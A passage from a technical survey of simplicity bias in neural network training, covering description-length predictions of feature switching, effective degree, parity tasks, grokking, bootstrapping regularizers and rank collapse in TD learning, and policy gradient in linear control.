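| 1,000 | 1,000 | **831** | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,076 | **2,000** |

Memorizing takes the fewest bits up to about 106 examples, the color rule from there to about 2,440, and the shape rule beyond that. If the color were right 90% of the time, it would leave only 0.47 bits per label to encode, and the shape rule would not take the fewest bits until about 4,220 examples. A more reliable shortcut therefore remains the shortest description for longer as data is added. The trade-off resembles the free energy formula for Bayesian learning, except that the complexity penalty is fixed here instead of growing with log n.

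Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of a rule from how the network learns it. They shuffled every feature except one, trained the network on more and more examples, and added up the network's excess loss on new examples before it had fully learned the feature. Under this measure, a feature that the network learns from a few examples counts as simple. The measure depends on the network and the training method.

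They then trained networks with all the features present and recorded the amount of data at which the main feature changed. Across their variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely and adopt the other. The predictions also rely on measurements of the same kind of network, so they don't explain why color is easier for it than shape. But each measurement involved a single feature, so it is informative that together they predict well which feature a network will mainly use when all are present. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and nobody has yet tested the predictions on large ones.

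More data can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. In another version, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit's shape. Each image also contained one of 100 pixel patterns, which showed whether red meant "high" or "low" in that image. A network that had memorized the patterns could always work out the label from color and pattern together. The networks relied mostly on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to color and pattern when trained on more. That method would not work on images with unfamiliar patterns. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch.

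### Effective degree as a predictor and as a penalty

Effective degree measures simplicity without reference to how quickly a network learns. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues blend one input gradually into another and write the network's output along the way as a weighted sum of standard polynomials T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, plus a constant. They multiply the size of each weight by the polynomial's degree and add up the results. Suppose that x runs from −1 at one image to 1 at the other. The outputs

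0.5 + 0.5·T₁(x) and 0.5 + 0.3·T₁(x) + 0.2·T₅(x)

both go from 0 to 1. The first is a straight line with an effective degree of 0.5. The second goes up and down on the way and has an effective degree of 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.3.

In the image classifier described in the first section, effective degree followed the gap between training and test accuracy more closely than sharpness, the opposite of flatness, did. The result also held for a small image transformer and for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, after further training on ImageNet. In the CLIP models, sharper solutions had smaller gaps, while a higher effective degree went with a larger gap.

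A correlation like this might arise because a third factor affects both quantities, so Zhang and colleagues also added effective degree to the loss as a penalty. On CIFAR10, this raised an image transformer's test accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%, whereas penalizing sharpness hardly helped. On ImageNet, the gain was 1.4 points with a basic training recipe and 0.6 with a stronger one. On three language tasks, the gains were about as large as the spread between runs, or smaller. When they blended images of random pixels instead of real ones, the gain on CIFAR10 disappeared. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how simple the function is near realistic inputs.

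The penalty did not make the network rely less on the digits and more on the vehicles. With it, accuracy on images with randomized digits was 47.95%, practically the same as before. This is expected, since a simple function of the digit already fits every training label, and penalizing complexity does not push the network towards a different function.

### How much simplicity an image task needs

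Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models. They replaced the ReLUs with smoother functions in the convolutional versions and rescaled the normalization layers in the transformer version. They then measured the ratio of the output's sensitivity to low frequencies (broad shapes in an image) to its sensitivity to high frequencies (fine detail). In one network, the smoother functions raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, so the network's function became simpler by this measure.

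The best setting depended on the images. On CIFAR10 and two newer test sets for the same classes, strong smoothing raised that network's average accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, milder smoothing worked best. The transformer, which already had a stronger bias, did best on these photographs when its function was slightly more complex than the original. Chang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR10's tiny images contain mostly broad shapes, whereas recognizing an animal in a cluttered scene takes finer detail. Accuracy often differed by less than a point between neighboring settings, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

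The results were different for adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause mistakes. Under one standard attack, strong smoothing reduced accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6%, and most other attacks were also more effective against simpler networks. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness needs a more complex function. But most of these attacks use the network's gradients, and smoother networks may give the attacker more useful gradients. Images designed to fool a smoothed network also fooled a different network slightly more often, which fits this explanation.

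### Parity, with and without noise

Networks don't always prefer functions of low sensitivity. Paren trained a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers) on the parity of half the bits in a string. With 16 bits, both learned the function perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. This parity is as sensitive as a typical random function, because changing one of the 16 bits at random reverses the answer half the time for both. But its description is very short, since it only has to list eight positions, so description length explains this result better than sensitivity does.

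The two networks performed differently on longer strings. With 80,000 examples and a fixed 10,000 training steps, the MLP handled strings of up to 22 bits. The transformer did best with only 8,000 examples, and when every example was new it failed on anything longer than 10 bits. This was partly because it learned slowly. With 18 bits and 80,000 examples, the transformer got only 50.6% of its *training* examples right, so it hadn't settled on a simple rule that fit the data. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100% on both training and test data.

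When Paren made some labels wrong, the errors affected the transformer less than the MLP, which tended to memorize them. He attributes both the transformer's tolerance of noise and its trouble with long parities to a stronger simplicity bias. The comparison is loose, however, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and used dropout, weight decay and a different learning rate.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, tested the bias more directly by adding noise to the inputs. They flipped some of the bits in each training string but kept the original label, then checked whether the network had learned the original rule. Transformers often learned parities of a few bits and majority votes among an odd number of bits. They mostly failed to learn random functions of five to eight bits, even though their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

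Noisy inputs can make a simpler rule more accurate than the true one. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when three bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.25 before the network receives it. If the network receives 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is "no". Always answering "no" is right 87.5% of the time on noisy strings, compared with 85.5% for the true rule. For parities and majorities of an odd number of bits, no other rule predicts better than the true one, even when the inputs are noisy.

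In cases like this, any method that minimizes the loss will fail to learn the true rule, whether or not it has a simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues therefore built a "trap", a target function with a much less sensitive rival that was almost equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers learned the rival. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, also failed to learn the true function, but they memorized the training data instead. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers learned the true function, but only if the term had the right strength. This is good evidence that a bias toward low sensitivity had led the transformers to learn the rival.

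### Grokking

In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic. A typical task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on perhaps 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon gets all of those right, while doing no better than chance on the rest. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the other pairs rises to nearly 100%.

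Many researchers have attributed the late change to weight decay. The two-weight model from earlier sections shows how this could work. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2). Gradient descent from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), as before, and the model predicts 7 for the new input instead of 4. Only weight decay can remove the surplus of (2, −1) in the weights. The training error halves at every step, but if weight decay removes 0.01% of the weights per step, the surplus takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The prediction for the new input therefore drifts from 7 towards 4 long after the model has fitted its training data. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves the general linear case and reports that the delay in modular addition follows the predicted scaling.

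In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in 293 training runs that the delay between memorizing the training data and generalizing was roughly inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. Their theory covers only a middle range of weight decay. With too little, the network in effect stays at the memorizing solution, and with too much, it can't reach a general solution with a low loss.

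Networks trained without weight decay often fail to grok. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced such failures to rounding errors. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, as in the maximum-margin theorem. The loss involves a sum of exponentials of these outputs, and at the usual 32-bit precision a computer rounds 1 + e⁻¹⁷ to 1. When the correct output is far enough above the others, the loss on that example rounds to zero, the gradient that should improve the correct output vanishes, and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the outputs small, which helps explain why it can look necessary for grokking.

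Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Their networks then grokked without weight decay while the weight norm rose substantially, so a shrinking norm isn't necessary for grokking. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the outputs also got rid of most of the delay.

Other experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on modular division without weight decay, and its weight norm grew throughout. Its effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around the time the loss on new data dropped, and then fell. The final function was therefore simpler than the memorizing one by effective degree, but not by weight norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values also led to grokking while the Euclidean norm increased. *What Can Grokking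 Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that networks generalized quickly and reliably when the researchers kept resetting the weights to their original norm, and attributes this to the effective learning rate. So when weight decay does help, it may be by keeping the updates large relative to the weights.

There is now also a proof that grokking can occur without weight decay, at least in a toy model. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, gave a model one weak feature that always predicts the label and many strong features that are pure noise. The weight on the useful feature is a product of two trained numbers, so it grows slowly from a small start, like the singular values in a matrix factorization. The model fits the noise quickly, and with n examples, d noise features and a useful feature of strength ε, it learns the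 useful one on a time scale of

1 / (2ε·(1 − d/n)).

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, this is 500 units of training time without weight decay, or 50 if the useful feature is ten times as strong. With the weaker feature, weight decay above about 0.00017 would stop the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy, because it suppresses the useful weight too.

Weight decay is thus one possible cause of grokking, and when it is the cause, it also determines how long the delay lasts. In all these accounts, the network can quickly fit the training data in a way that doesn't generalize, but only slowly in a way that does. How quickly it fits the data depends on the form of the inputs as well as the task. Prieto and colleagues usually gave each number its own input unit, but when they represented each number with a random 14-digit binary code, memorization became harder and the delay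 disappeared.

These experiments show a simplicity bias that researchers can measure well enough to predict when a network will start or stop relying on a feature. But the bias favors whatever is simple for that particular network and those inputs, so the network may rely on a digit's color even when the label depends on its shape.

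## Theorems on value learning, and the assumptions that fail there

The theorems on weight decay and gradient descent describe a network that learns from a fixed list of examples with fixed answers. Agents that learn from rewards seldom have fixed examples or fixed answers. The table lists five assumptions behind the supervised results and where each one fails. In the last column, the agent learns offline: it bootstraps from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new.

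| Assumption | TD learning while acting | Policy gradient | Offline TD learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data distribution stays fixed | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The targets stay fixed | Fails | Fails, as returns change with the policy | Fails |
| Updates follow the gradient of one function | Fails in general | Holds in theory, often not in practice | Fails in general |
| Solutions with a perfect training score are equally good on the training data | Can fail | Holds if the score is the true expected return | Often fails |
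| Test data resemble the training data | Fails in part | Holds if the task stays the same | Fails if the new policy acts differently |

The data change because a better policy takes the agent to different states. If the agent keeps every episode and trains on all of them, the k-th episode makes up 1/k of the data when it is added. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, showed that with fixed targets, the gradient at the start of each new round of training also shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The agent then reacts less and less to new experience, whether or not its network prefers simple functions.

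Bootstrapped targets change too, so TD learning generally doesn't descend any fixed loss. In the grid from the first section, let b be the estimate for the square next to the coin and a the estimate for the square before it. TD learning moves a in proportion to 0.9·b − a, and b in proportion to 1 − b. If these expressions were the slopes of a single function, the derivative of the first with respect to b would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. These derivatives are 0.9 and 0, so no such function exists. *TD Convergence* (2023) therefore treats TD learning as minimizing a function that changes at every step. The estimates still reach the right values here, so learning can succeed without a fixed loss, but theorems about which minimum gradient descent tends to find no longer apply.

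The textbook policy gradient update follows the gradient of the expected return. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) point out that many implementations omit a discount on later moves, and prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

In supervised learning, every interpolating solution is right about the training examples, but a value function with zero TD error can be wrong even about the moves in its training data. Suppose the data include the move to the square next to the coin, but not the final move onto it. The true values of these moves are 0.9 and 1, but estimates of 9 and 10 also give zero TD error, since 9 = 0.9 × 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a similar example about replacing engines, in which the data leave out one combination of mileage and action. An estimate with zero TD error values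 a recorded action at 13.5, when the true value is 5.3. Full coverage removes the problem. According to *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a linear model with more features than states learns the correct value function if the data cover every state.

An offline agent also encounters unfamiliar situations once it acts, because it may choose actions that the agent that generated its training data avoided, often ones whose values it overestimates. An on-policy agent has this problem mainly when the task changes.

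### Adding noise to the TD update

With persistent noise in the targets, gradient descent drifts among the perfect solutions towards those with a small R, the sum of ‖∇f(xi)‖² over the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues repeated this argument for TD learning in *DR3*. Let Qi be the network's estimate for the i-th state-action pair in the data (a situation and the action taken in it), ri the reward, and Qi′ the estimate for the pair that follows. At each step, the weights move by −η·g plus random noise, where

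g = Σ ∇Qi · (Qi − ri − γ·Qi′).

Here γ is the discount. The estimate Qi′ depends on the same weights as Qi, but the update treats it as a constant. This is why g is not the gradient of a loss, and why there is no true Hessian. Kumar and colleagues use the derivative of g instead and call it the pseudo-Hessian. At a solution with zero TD error, it is

G = Σ ∇Qi (∇Qi − γ·∇Qi′)ᵀ.

With γ = 0, the pseudo-Hessian is the ordinary Hessian of the squared error at a perfect fit, which never pushes the weights away from the solution, but with bootstrapping it can. For example, suppose a model with one weight w assigns the value w to one state-action pair and 2w to the next, and all rewards are zero. The correct weight is 0, but at γ = 0.99 the pseudo-Hessian is 1 − 2·0.99 = −0.98. At a learning rate of 0.1, every step multiplies w by 1.098, so any nonzero error grows without limit.

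The theorem therefore begins by requiring that G never push the weights away from the solution. In an overparameterized network, there are also many directions in which G is zero, and there the noise decides. Suppose it has displaced the weights by a small random amount ν. Then, to first order:

- the bracket in g changes from zero to (∇Qi − γ·∇Qi′)·ν,
- the gradient in front of it changes from ∇Qi to ∇Qi + Hi·ν, where Hi is the matrix of second derivatives of Qi.

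The terms with a single ν average out. If the displacements are equally large in all directions, the product of the two changes leaves an average push proportional to

−Σ Hi (∇Qi − γ·∇Qi′).

Another term of the same order acts only in directions that the first-order update already controls. Now Hi·∇Qi is half the slope of ‖∇Qi‖², and Hi·∇Qi′ is the slope of the dot product ∇Qi·∇Qi′ if ∇Qi′ stays constant. The push thus lowers the size of each gradient, as in supervised learning, but also raises its similarity to the gradient for the next pair. Kumar and colleagues write the regularizer as

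R_TD = Σ ( ‖∇Qi‖² − γ·∇Qi·∇Qi′ ).

In the directions where G is zero, noisy training can settle only where this quantity is stationary, again treating ∇Qi′ as constant.

### Why successive states become alike

The last layer of a value network calculates Q = w·φ, where φ is the vector of features from the last hidden layer. The gradient of Q with respect to w is simply φ. If we consider only that layer and give every feature vector length 1, each pair contributes 1 − γ·cos(angle between successive features) to the regularizer. At γ = 0.99, the contributions are:

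| Successive features | Supervised term alone | TD regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.01 |
| 60° apart | 1 | 0.505 |
| At right angles | 1 | 1 |

The supervised regularizer is the same in both cases, but the TD regularizer pulls training towards giving successive states similar features. This pull may be stronger than the formula implies. The push derived above corresponds to a factor of 2γ in front of the dot product rather than γ, because differentiating a square produces a 2 and differentiating the dot product with one side fixed does not. With that factor, identical features would score −0.98 and features at right angles would still score 1.

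The simplified case leaves out the earlier layers, uneven noise and the length of the features. Feature length affects stability. Kumar and colleagues proved that TD learning on fixed features doesn't converge if the dot products of successive features add up to at least 1/γ times the sum of their squared lengths. Unit-length features cannot meet this condition, because their dot products are at most 1 and 1/γ is 1.0101. The one-weight model meets it easily, because its next feature is twice as long as the current one.

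The effect of R_TD also depends on where the next action comes from. If the next pairs are the pairs in the data in another order, R_TD can't fall below (1 − γ) times the sum of the squared gradients. Training then can't lower it indefinitely by growing the gradients, and Kumar and colleagues expect training to behave much like supervised learning. For features of equal length, though, R_TD is still lower when they are more similar. If the next pairs are not in the data, the supervised term doesn't limit the size of their gradients. With γ = 0.99, a next gradient ten times as long as the current one and in the same direction gives a score of 1 − 9.9 = −8.9. In their experiments, similarity kept rising when the targets used unseen actions, but not when they used recorded ones.

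The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The data set is fixed, and the solution has zero TD error on every transition in it.
- Each update contains fresh Gaussian noise with an average of zero.
- The learning rate is small, and the network's higher derivatives change smoothly.
- The pseudo-Hessian has the highest rank the data allow. It spans the same directions as the noise and the gradients of Q, and its main directions roughly line up with theirs.
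- The targets come from the current network, whereas practical methods usually take them from a delayed copy, called a target network.

The alignment condition is the hardest to justify, because the form of the noise in real training is unknown. Noise from random batches would vanish at such a solution, as it does in supervised learning. The theorem is also local, since it describes where noisy training can stay but not whether training gets there. It is uninformative for linear models, because their gradients never change and R_TD is constant.

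Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, reached a similar result without assumptions about the noise or the optimizer. They disturb the inputs of the value function instead of its weights, and calculate how much the TD error then varies. For any two random quantities X and Y,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y.

If X is γ times the change in the next estimate and Y is the change in the current one, the variances resemble the supervised regularizer, while the covariance term lowers the penalty when the estimates vary together. Unlike R_TD, this formula also penalizes a next estimate that is very sensitive by itself. But when the target comes from a frozen copy of the network, that extra penalty is constant, so it can affect training only once the copy changes. The two formulas agree on the covariance term, which suggests that the pull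 towards similarity doesn't depend on one particular model of noise.

### How repeated fitting shrinks feature rank

A year before *DR3*, *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studied how bootstrapping affects feature rank. Its measure, effective rank, is the smallest number of the feature matrix's singular values that add up to at least 99% of their total. If the values are 10, 5, 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the effective rank is three.

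The analysis divides training into rounds. Each round trains the network on the targets r + γQ, where Q is the previous round's estimate, and stops before the fit is perfect. In the kernel approximation, the network then learns a share of each pattern in the targets, and that share is larger for patterns the kernel favors.

Bootstrapping magnifies small differences between these shares. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. A network that captures 90% of each target settles where Q = 0.9·(1 + 0.99·Q), which gives a value of only about 8.3.

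| Share captured in each fit | Fitting the true value once | Many bootstrapped rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 90% | 90 | 8.3 |

Direct fitting leaves the two patterns almost equally strong, but bootstrapping leaves one six times as strong as the other. When strength concentrates in fewer patterns, the effective rank falls.

The theorem for this model shows that the matrix that turns rewards into value estimates loses effective rank along an infinite sequence of rounds, though the effective rank may rise in between. The proof assumes that another matrix, which combines the discount, the transitions and the imperfect fit, is normal (its eigenvectors are at right angles to one another). If that second matrix also has no negative or complex eigenvalues, the effective rank never rises. The theorem alone doesn't show that the loss is harmful. The matrix that turns rewards into value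 estimates can lose effective rank even when every fit is perfect and the estimates converge to the truth, because adding up rewards over a long future strengthens the patterns that persist from state to state. The damage in the example above comes from imperfect fits, which bootstrapping compounds.

Their other model is a deep network without ReLUs. Within a round, the singular values of its feature matrix follow almost the same equation as in deep matrix factorization, so the large ones outgrow the small ones. In supervised learning, the labels are fixed, so any detail the network drops still shows up as an error, which limits how much detail is lost. In TD learning, the network that dropped the detail also produces the next targets, so they can lack it too.

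This effect is clearest near the end of training, when the new targets almost equal the old estimates. Copying the previous weights would then fit the targets nearly perfectly, but a bias toward low rank can lead to a lower-rank solution with a little more error. The theorem shows that the rank can't rise in such a round and falls if any error remains. The proof assumes that each round ends at the best trade-off between TD error and rank. This is a simplification for gradient descent, because the exact form of its bias toward low rank is unknown. Both models also assume a fixed policy and a fixed data set.

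### Simple by rank, but a worse value function

A network that has lost feature rank is simpler by that measure, but not necessarily by frequency or description length, since even a single feature can be a complicated function of the input. Low rank also doesn't prevent the network from representing its current value function, because one feature equal to that function would be enough.

The problem comes when the targets change. Take a corridor of four squares whose correct values, from left to right, are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and a network with a single feature equal to these values. If the coin moves to the left end, the correct values reverse. The last layer can only multiply its one feature by a constant, and the closest fit is about 0.71, 0.79, 0.88 and 0.97, so the agent still walks to the wrong end. The earlier layers could learn another feature, but by the equation for singular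 values, a direction that has shrunk almost to zero recovers slowly. This problem doesn't arise in supervised learning with fixed labels, but an agent's targets change every time its policy improves.

Similar features for successive states can make value estimates wrong even if the task stays the same. Suppose a move earns a reward of 1 and no further reward follows, so its value is 1. If the network gives this state-action pair and the next one identical features, it must give them the same value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the TD error on that transition is then zero only where Q = 1 + 0.99·Q, at Q = 100, which would be the correct value if the reward repeated forever. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how this error can reinforce itself in Q-learning, a TD method whose target uses the next action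 with the highest estimate. A reward raises the estimate for the same action in the next state, which makes that action more likely to have the highest estimate and so to raise the next target.

A high rank isn't always better. Kumar and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that the table of optimal values, with a row for each state and a column for each action, may well have a low rank, and that earlier work found this helpful. If the values depend on a few features, a network with just those features should generalize well. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) also reports that low rank and runaway value estimates don't always occur together.

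### Results that point the other way

Theory also gives reasons to expect TD learning to make networks treat states *less* alike. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied which patterns in a value function it learns first. They begin with a table that stores a separate value for each state. If a pattern keeps its shape from one state to the next but changes in size by a factor λ on average, the error in it shrinks as

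e^(−(1 − γλ)·t).

λ is 1 for a pattern with the same value in every state and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. At γ = 0.99, the error in the constant pattern takes 69 units of training time to halve, compared with 0.35 for the alternating pattern. Regression on the actual returns would halve both errors in 0.69 units. TD learning therefore learns rough patterns first, the opposite of spectral bias, although "rough" here refers to change from one state to the next rather than change under small alterations to the input.

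A neural network combines both tendencies, because its kernel favors patterns that are smooth in the input. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting rough targets early on teaches the network to update states separately, like a lookup table, so it generalizes less. Their argument need not conflict with the *DR3* theorem, because the two apply to different stages. Their argument mainly concerns early training, when rewards have not yet spread through the value function, while the theorem describes noise around a solution with zero TD error. A network could first learn to separate states and later lose some of those distinctions.

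Other theorems show that bootstrapping can be stable and that overparameterization isn't harmful in itself. In *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proved that combining a target network with overparameterized linear features makes value estimates converge under weaker conditions, and that neither provides this guarantee alone.

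In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) extended the convergence results to networks that learn features. They analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer, and added Gaussian noise and a penalty on the squared weights to the TD update. These additions would pull the network towards a single best solution if the targets were fixed. Bootstrapping makes that solution move, but training still converges to a unique fixed point if the pull is stronger than the loss's sensitivity to changes in the target.

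This stability makes the value function less accurate. If the network can represent the true value function, its typical error is at most

√( τ·D / (1 − γ) ),

where τ is the strength of the noise and D is the KL divergence between the distribution of weights that gives the true values and a Gaussian around zero. At γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01 and D = 1, the bound is 1, on a scale where values can reach 100. More noise can help meet the stability condition but loosens this bound. Explicit regularization also does the selecting here, since only one fixed point remains, so the theorem doesn't show what unregularized TD learning would prefer.

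Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that bootstrapping can also create useful features. They constructed tasks in which the correct values depend on unknown quadratic functions of d observed numbers. A single TD step aligned the hidden layer with these functions. As a result, the useful part of the estimate changed 2(d + 1) times as much as when only the output layer learned, or 22 times as much for d = 10. Even inaccurate estimates for later stages of a task provided a training signal for earlier stages that had no rewards of their own.

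But their agent uses a separate network for each stage of the task and collects fresh data for every update. Successive estimates therefore share no weights, so the dot product ∇Qi·∇Qi′ is always zero and the second term of R_TD disappears. The theorem shows that moving, inaccurate targets don't have to ruin a network's features, but it doesn't cover the usual design, where one network estimates the values of both the current state and the next.

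## Theorems on policy gradient, and whether simple policies should be expected

A standard reason to prefer short descriptions when making predictions is that they are scarce. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A short code given to one hypothesis can't be used for another, just as giving one hypothesis more probability leaves less for the rest, so the short codes should go to the most likely hypotheses.

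Researchers in AI alignment have debated whether anything like this holds for policies. Expected returns don't have to add up to a fixed total, so if the return from one of the six shortest routes to the coin turns out to be higher than the agent thought, the returns from the other five don't have to be lower. An optimal policy also gets the same return whether it is a one-line rule or a huge table with an entry for every observation. So it isn't obvious why anyone should want the simple one, or expect training to find it.

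### Arguments for simple policies

One reply is that an agent that prefers simple explanations will usually act on a simple model of its environment, and the best policy for a simple model also has a short description. That policy can be described by the model followed by the instruction "find the best policy for this", which adds the same number of bits whatever the model is.

That works for description length, but not for the size of the network that has to compute the policy. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems in which a small, shallow network can represent the rules of the environment, but representing the optimal policy is NP-complete (as hard as the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check). This could happen in a game that shows the agent a long list of logical conditions on 100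 yes/no variables. The agent can quit at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and get a reward of 1 if every condition holds. Checking a finished assignment is easy, but the best first move depends on whether any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments satisfies every condition. The paper also constructs problems in which the rules and the policy are easy to represent and only the value function is hard to represent.

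Another argument starts from the noise in return estimates, since an agent has to estimate a policy's expected return from a limited number of episodes. Suppose that 1,000 complicated policies all have a true return of 0.5, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.82, which will usually beat the estimate for a single simple policy with a true return of 0.6. To choose well, the agent has to lower its estimate for a policy that it picked from a large set.

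This is the Occam bound from the first section with returns in place of accuracy. Shalizi's objection applies again, since any small set of candidates chosen in advance would work equally well. The argument also gets weaker with more data. With 100 times as many episodes per policy, the luckiest complicated policy appears to earn only about 0.53, so the better policy is chosen.

One can also treat acting as a kind of prediction. The agent assigns probabilities to its own actions, as it does to everything else, and then conditions on a good outcome. A preference for simple hypotheses then automatically applies to policies too. Critics object that this assumes a bias towards simple policies without explaining what that bias is good for.

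### What the usual training methods reward

Deep reinforcement learning usually adds an entropy bonus during training. Many people had assumed, until the debate corrected them, that policies get the same regularization as classifiers. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. With four moves, it is 0 for "always go right" and ln 4, about 1.39, for "pick any move at random". Both policies can be described in one line, so entropy is a poor measure of internal simplicity.

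*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that popular reinforcement learning algorithms left out weight decay and dropout, then tested adding them to four algorithms on nine control tasks with simulated robots. A penalty on the squared weights of the policy network clearly improved the final return in 52.8% of the combinations of algorithm and task, compared with 44.4% for an entropy bonus and 33.3% for dropout. At a well-chosen strength, neither the weight penalty nor the entropy bonus ever clearly did harm, but dropout often did. Regularizing the value network usually didn't help. These results count against the conclusion, drawn by some participants, that simplicity is useful in reinforcement learning only for the parts that make predictions, such as value functions.

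The agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so the improvement isn't evidence of better generalization to new situations. It may not come from simpler policies either, since weight decay also changes the effective size of the training steps. But the improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that only predictors benefit from penalties like weight decay.

An entropy bonus might still simplify the network indirectly. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents at each of five bonus strengths to control chaotic systems, then added noise to what the agents observed. Entropy-regularized policies coped better with the noise, and measures of weight size and flatness were related to this robustness. However, the networks had only two layers of 64 units, and this relationship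 doesn't show that flatness or smaller weights caused the robustness.

Researchers can also reward simple behavior directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) adds a reward for action sequences that a compression program can shorten. The resulting agents often performed better and were more robust than those trained with the underlying method, which has an entropy bonus and tends to choose at random among equally good paths. The actions of a simulated two-legged walker became more compressible as it learned. The theorems below cover policy gradient without an added preference for simplicity.

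### A linear controller learns from the states it visits

The clearest theorem concerns linear control, where the state of a system is a list of numbers x and the policy is a matrix K. At each step the policy applies the control Kx, and the next state is Ax + BKx, where the matrices A and B describe the system. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Razin and colleagues initialized K at zero and trained it by policy gradient, using only a few starting states. With so few, many choices of K have the lowest possible training cost, but they act differently when the system starts in other states.

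One example has two dimensions, a horizon of 2, and B equal to the identity, so the control adds to the state. Training always starts from e1 = (1, 0), and we test the controller from e2 = (0, 1). The error is the squared length of the state one step after e2, which a perfect controller reduces to 0.

First let A be the identity, which leaves every state where it is. A run from e1 then visits only multiples of e1. The control at e2 never affects the cost, so its gradient is zero and it stays at zero. The error from e2 remains at 1.

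Now let A swap e1 and e2. With no control, a run goes from e1 to e2 and back to e1, so training does get information about e2. Let c be the length of the state one step after e1, and b the length one step after e2. Both start at 1. By symmetry the directions don't change during training, and the cost is

1 + c² + b²c².

With very small steps, gradient descent changes c at the rate −2c(1 + b²) and b at the rate −2bc². Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that

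ln b + b²/2 = c²/2

throughout training. Training ends when c reaches 0, so b² must satisfy ln b² + b² = 0, which gives b² = 0.567. The error from e2 has fallen from 1 to 0.567, although no run ever started there.

It stops at 0.567 because b improves only while c is above zero. Once the controller sends e1 straight to zero, its runs no longer pass through e2, so it has nothing more to learn from. A larger learning rate helps. With a rate of 1/4, the first step takes c to exactly 0 and b to ½, which gives an error of 0.25.

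| Controller for the swapping system | Control at e1 | Control at e2 | Squared norm of K | Error from e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | −e2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, tiny steps | −e2 | −0.25·e1 | 1.06 | 0.567 |
| Policy gradient, one step of 1/4 | −e2 | −0.5·e1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | −e2 | −e1 | 2 | 0 |

All four controllers have the same training cost. The one with the smallest norm applies no control at e2 and performs worst when started there, so a preference for small weights would have been harmful. The policy gradient solutions also have a higher rank than the smallest-norm controller (two instead of one).

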